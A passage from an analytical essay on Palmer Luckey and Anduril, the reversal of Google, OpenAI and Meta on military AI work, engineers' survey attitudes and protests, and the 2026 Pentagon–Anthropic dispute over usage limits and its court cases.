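Luckey knows that his appearance helps him. "Sometimes it pays to be a caricature and a character," he told the Hoover interviewer, adding that a charismatic man with a mullet and a Hawaiian shirt probably does better at the Pentagon than he should. Officials have learned to expect breakthroughs from people who look odd.

Luckey's public persona is consistent and appears sincere. His games company ModRetro sells the Chromatic, a copy of Nintendo's Game Boy Color, and in 2025 it released an Anduril edition, advertised as using the same metal alloy as Anduril's attack drones. Anduril recruited engineers that year with the slogan "Don't Work at Anduril", and in 2026 it launched a race for self-flying drones with jobs among the prizes. Luckey also argues with strangers online and has said, "I build cruise missiles, and I post on X." He told the DealBook audience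 that he owns a missile base 200 feet underground.

The strangest example is a virtual reality headset Luckey announced in November 2022, with explosive charges that would kill the wearer if they lost the game. He copied the idea from *Sword Art Online*, a Japanese series whose story begins that same month. He called the headset office art, and nobody wore it. Robinson treats it as evidence that Luckey sees human beings as toy figures. It was more likely a fan's macabre tribute, although the head of Lockheed Martin probably wouldn't publish one.

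Legacy contractors try not to be interesting, but Luckey gets more attention for a talk about munitions stockpiles than any contractor could buy. Common Dreams noted that other corporate leaders were usually restrained when they talked about the military, while Luckey openly attacked its buying habits. Reporters get a quotation from him nearly every time. He got an article for predicting that future wars would be decided underground and saying that he sounded insane (Novak (2025), in *Palmer Luckey Wants to Take War Underground*). TechRadar made his lines its quote of the day in June and August 2026, wrongly calling him chief executive the first time and misspelling his name as "Lucky" the second (TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*).

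Recruits may plausibly see the shirt and the games as a sign that a programmer can make weapons without becoming a different kind of person, but there is little evidence for this. Scott Sanders, an early employee who had never wanted to work in defense again, recalled that the promise to change how technology reaches soldiers and Marines won him over, and he did not mention the clothes (Sacra's *Scott Sanders, chief growth officer at Forterra*).

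### Wars with nobody in them

Vanderborght and Nadibaidze make the academic version of the glamorization charge in *Demonstrating the Future of War*. They object to the polished videos in which defense tech companies show their products winning imaginary battles. For the study behind the essay, they collected videos of Anduril's Lattice and of TITAN, a Palantir truck that helps soldiers find targets, from the companies' websites and social media. They asked what each video shows, who appears in it, and how it portrays war and the enemy. They looked for themes and did not count anything.

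In the main eight-minute Lattice video, aircraft cross empty seas and bare mountains, the enemy appears as red dots on a screen, and nobody gets hurt. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that such videos make war look clean and precise, and that companies use them to pose as experts on future wars, which the companies say the West can win only with AI. They see Luckey's TED talk as another example, with Luckey playing "an eccentric, no-nonsense arms dealer". Neither of his Taiwan stories mentions a dead civilian, though the island has 23 million people, and the only civilians he described in mortal danger on stage were the imaginary children on the school bus.

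Anyone can check this description against the videos, but the study did not measure how they affect viewers. It also did not compare Anduril with the legacy contractors, whose advertisements do not show corpses either. Car advertisements also leave out crashes, but a crash is a failure of the car, while a missile that kills people has usually worked as intended.

Luckey's own words only partly support the charge. He makes weapons exciting, as when he promised the Army headsets like an "Iron Man helmet" (Axios), but he is blunter than his competitors about what they are for. He says "killer robots" and "tools of violence", while Schimpf, in the video, talks about "the delivery of effects", the sort of phrase arms makers have used for decades to avoid mentioning death. At Pepperdine, Luckey argued that the excitement serves a purpose: "We're not just trying to build cool stuff." His admirers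 regard his clothes as a distraction. The Free Press founder Bari Weiss introduced him by saying he looked more like the singer Jimmy Buffett than General Patton, and warned listeners not to be deceived (The Free Press' *Palmer Luckey and the Future of American Power*).

### When the weapons fail

The machines in the videos also never break down, but the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported in late November 2025 that Anduril's sometimes do. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut themselves down during a test in May, and two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November, one of them falling about 8,000 feet.

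Anduril replied in a statement that it does "fail … a lot" because it runs thousands of tests a year to find faults (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). After one Altius launch tube recoiled dangerously, engineers fixed the software and the drone flew two days later. Luckey complained that the Journal had treated ordinary setbacks as proof of failure. He argued that a boat that stops after a faulty command is doing the right thing (TBPN Digest, 2025). Apparently undeterred, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Air Force demonstration, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

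This is a good defense of failed tests. SpaceX blew up many rockets before it built reliable ones, and a company that never fails a test is probably not testing much. But the defense does not cover weapons already used in war. Anduril delivered about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023 under a $40 million contract, and it concedes that Russian jamming early in the war left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. At that rate an army needs seven to ten drones for each hit. The contract comes to about $400,000 per drone, though the price may include launchers and training. Yet in *I Saw the Future of War*, when Luckey (2025) told students in Taiwan what he had learned from Ukraine, he praised drones that cost a few thousand dollars.

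He has also claimed that Altius drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" worth of Russian equipment. Luckey is the main source for that figure, and he has called himself a propagandist. Former staff, officials and drone operators interviewed by The Defense Post described a gap between the company's public claims and its performance in the field. The two accounts could both be true if a few drones hit expensive radars. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Ukraine treats the performance of its weapons as a state secret.

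Production may be a more serious problem than crashes. In March 2026, WIRED published an investigation of safety and equipment problems, based on interviews with 37 current and former workers. Anduril called some of the claims inaccurate or misleading and declined to answer them individually. Luckey dismissed some as "whining", while Stephens said the company was fixing problems as it found them. According to The Next Web (2026), Anduril had planned to start mass-producing rocket motors in July 2025, but four people told reporters a year later that it had not begun. Luckey's plan for Taiwan depends on making weapons faster than China can, and most missiles need a rocket motor.

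## What technology companies and their workers did

Anduril's trouble with drones and rocket motors did not put off the large technology companies. Between December 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI and Meta became Anduril's partners, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons. These decisions can be dated from executives' announcements, but it is much harder to establish whether the companies' engineers changed their minds too.

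### Google, OpenAI and Meta reverse themselves

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, moved toward defense work first. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" work until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. On December 4, 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril to defend against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks to detect, assess and respond to threats in real time, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Anti-drone work was an easy place to start because shooting down a drone usually doesn't kill anyone.

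On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its published AI principles a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had included weapons (Bloomberg Law, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025). It also dropped its promise not to build certain surveillance tools. In a blog post, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited "global competition" for leadership in AI and an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", and said that democracies should lead (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025). This was a striking change for Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. When he and his partners sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that the military would never use its technology.

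On May 29, 2025, Meta agreed to work with Anduril on headsets that would show soldiers information about the battlefield and let them control drones. The companies said that private capital had paid for the work, without taxpayer support, and that using parts developed for consumers would save the military billions of dollars (ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025)). They had already submitted a joint proposal for the Army's next headset program, however, so they did intend to receive public money later. Luckey said he was glad to be working with Meta again and that his mission had long been "to turn warfighters into technomancers", according to Army Technology.

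### What the engineers thought

In a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Aiken, Kagan and Page asked 160 AI professionals in American industry which reason for working on a Defense Department AI contract they found most convincing, and which reason for not working on one. The title of the resulting paper, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), quotes answers to those questions.

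Most of the 160 felt positive or neutral about such work. Those who did not want it most often cited discomfort with how the department would use the technology and fear of causing harm, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). The questionnaire also described particular projects, including an augmented reality headset to make soldiers more effective in battle, which is close to what Meta and Anduril are now building. It had no direct questions about autonomous weapons.

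Between December 2020 and April 2021, the research institute RAND surveyed a larger group of 1,178 software engineers, drawn from Silicon Valley, traditional defense contractors and alumni of computer science programs. RAND found no unbridgeable divide between them, but at least a third of the respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI (ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). Academics were more critical. In a survey from about the same time, researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected less to other military projects.

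Only about 1 percent of the people invited to the CSET and RAND surveys responded, so the results may not represent the industry. If they are even roughly right, most programmers did not object to military work as such two years after Maven, and Luckey and others had less hostility to overcome than the Google revolt suggested.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a comparable group the same questions. The closest is a poll by SmarterX, which the company calls informal, of 91 people who listen to its AI podcast. Most of them thought the AI company Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon certain uses of its models. Claims that engineers' attitudes have been transformed since 2018 are therefore based on what companies did and which employees protested.

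### More letters, less leverage

Employees kept protesting. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people, by the organizers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts.

The largest protests came in 2026. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The Decoder counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 in total, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of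 Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company made a similar appeal.

Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon despite opposition from employees. When news of the likely deal leaked in April, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the number later reached about a thousand, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

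One in twenty employees had signed the Maven letter. A thousand signatures in 2026 are roughly one in 190 employees of Google's parent company, which has more than doubled in size since then. But this drop is poor evidence that the other employees approve. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they had used to organize. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract.

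The demands had also become narrower. The Maven signers wanted Google out of "the business of war", while "We Will Not Be Divided" objected to only two uses. Some of its signers may well want a complete ban and have settled for what they thought they could get. Still, a letter objecting to only two military uses would have been unusual at Google in 2018.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The two uses came from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had put its models on classified government networks before any other leading AI company, and that defense agencies used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the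 Defense Department.

Anthropic's contracts excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that mass surveillance at home is incompatible with democracy, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI is too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it.

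In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the wording. Amodei refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

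The government had previously used that label only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that Claude could hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it. The Pentagon kept using Claude, and Emil Michael said the Pentagon would make exceptions to the deadline for sensitive operations.

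OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but within days it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained the same safeguards. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI and Microsoft supported Anthropic's effort to overturn the designation, and employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

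By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted "any lawful" use. Under Google's contract, its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

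The courts have so far split. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She held that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticizing it in public. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a 2018 procurement law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would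 probably grant it.

### Luckey's argument from democracy

Luckey sided with the Pentagon in posts and interviews in early March, and told Axios that he would have been even more forceful. He argued that voters choose the leaders who decide what the military may do, and that a contractor that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from them. He told the New York Post that anyone who wants defense companies to set limits beyond those in the law wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

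Luckey argued that even a harmless-looking condition such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" has this effect, because somebody must decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. With many suppliers, a commander would have to check each operation against what Luckey called a "patchwork" of company rules (Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026)).

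The podcast host Rob Wiblin considered this the strongest version of the charge that Anthropic had behaved undemocratically. He agreed that the military has good reason to prefer suppliers that set no conditions, and that this might justify ending the contract, but argued that a company that declines to sell something is not governing anybody. He thought Luckey used the phrase "believe in democracy" to blur the difference between letting elected leaders make policy and forcing citizens to work on whatever those leaders want. Amodei had already conceded that the Pentagon may choose other contractors, so the two sides mainly disagreed about whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

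Project Maven continued after Google withdrew from it, so the president lost a supplier but could still pursue the policy. This counts against Luckey's argument about the withdrawal. He said that letting companies walk away like that would have given Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president.

Luckey's argument is stronger when the supplier is hard to replace. For a time, Anthropic was the only leading AI company on the classified network. The Pentagon could not easily go elsewhere, so Anthropic's conditions carried more weight than an ordinary refusal. Even then, according to Wiblin, the contract did not allow Anthropic to cut the military off suddenly. The Pentagon also became less dependent on Anthropic as its competitors signed agreements.

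Luckey weakened his own principle in the Axios interview when he said that somebody more tactful could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies" from the Pentagon. If limits in a contract put executives above elected leaders, it should not matter how tactfully the executives ask for them. His refusal to build biological weapons does not test the principle, because American law already forbids them.

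It is also not entirely clear which elected leaders he means. Hegseth, who was appointed rather than elected, introduced the "any lawful use" rule by directive. The blogger John Gruber (2026) shared the worry about corporatocracy but observed that Congress had played no part in the affair. If Congress passed a law on autonomous weapons or on buying Americans' data, Anthropic's conditions would matter much less.

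In a poll of 1,976 adults on February 25, 53 percent said AI companies should be able to restrict such uses, and 29 percent said they must give the military full access (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026)). Only 21 percent favored deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent supported research without deployment. After Luckey made his case, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12 and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. These results make it awkward to defend full military access on democratic grounds, though Luckey could say that voters should change the policy by electing somebody else.

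### Ukraine, China, money and Trump

Events outside the industry might explain the companies' reversals without Luckey's influence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 fits the behavior of investors best, and Boyle herself credits it. It fits the large companies less well, since OpenAI changed its policy almost two years after the invasion and Google dropped its pledge almost three years after. Google had also started to pursue a large Pentagon cloud contract in late 2021, before the war, and won a share of it in December 2022. The invasion probably made military work more respectable, but it did not force anyone to take it on.

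Rivalry with China is the reason Google's executives came closest to giving for revising the company's principles in 2025. Defense tech companies had argued for years that the rivalry called for speed and deregulation, and Anduril published a 7,000-word call for changes in how the Pentagon buys technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). But American officials were already worried about Chinese AI when Google gave up Maven, so the rivalry alone cannot explain why the company acted in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the best American ones two weeks before Google's announcement, but Google had probably begun revising its principles before then.

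Money explains Google's defense work less well than it explains a startup's. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million, or about 0.05 percent of its parent company's revenue of about $400 billion that year. Larger contracts were possible, since the Brennan Center reports that the department's budget rose by more than 13 percent to $1 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year. A rich new customer mattered more to OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year.

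Trump's return to office fits the dates most closely, though it sped up a change that had already begun. OpenAI had changed its policy while Joe Biden was president, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defense agencies the day before the 2024 election. OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril a month after Trump won, Google dropped its pledge two weeks after his inauguration, which its chief executive attended, and Meta's deal followed in May. By 2026 his administration had also made it dangerous for companies to reject the Pentagon's terms, and Google's managers could cite Anthropic as an example when warning their staff of the legal and business risks.

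### What is left for Luckey

Luckey's best-known talks came too late to have started Silicon Valley's turn toward defense work. He spoke at Pepperdine nine months after OpenAI changed its policy, and at TED two months after Google dropped its pledge. A month before the TED talk, a16z was already describing American Dynamism as a movement.

Anduril is a more likely explanation for the turn than the speeches. It had been selling to the government since 2017, and investors valued it at $14 billion by November 2024, when Mathews (2024) called Luckey "the face of change in the defense industry". Executives elsewhere could see that a company might do defense work openly and still attract money and engineers. Anduril also gave OpenAI and Meta a partner with experience selling to the Pentagon. Meta might have moved into military headsets without Luckey, who had founded its headset business, but he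 made it much easier.

Luckey's effect on individual engineers is harder to trace. The critic Nathan Robinson wrote in Current Affairs that people join him partly because they enjoy working on cool weapons, but that is an outsider's guess. Recruits have given other reasons. Scott Sanders said he joined because of Anduril's promise to change how technology reaches troops. Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX are now the most sought-after defense employers among Stanford University students, a reporter told Marketplace. The reporter said students have been looking at defense work partly because investors have poured money into it and large technology companies are hiring fewer graduates. One student did not want a military job, but it was her only offer.
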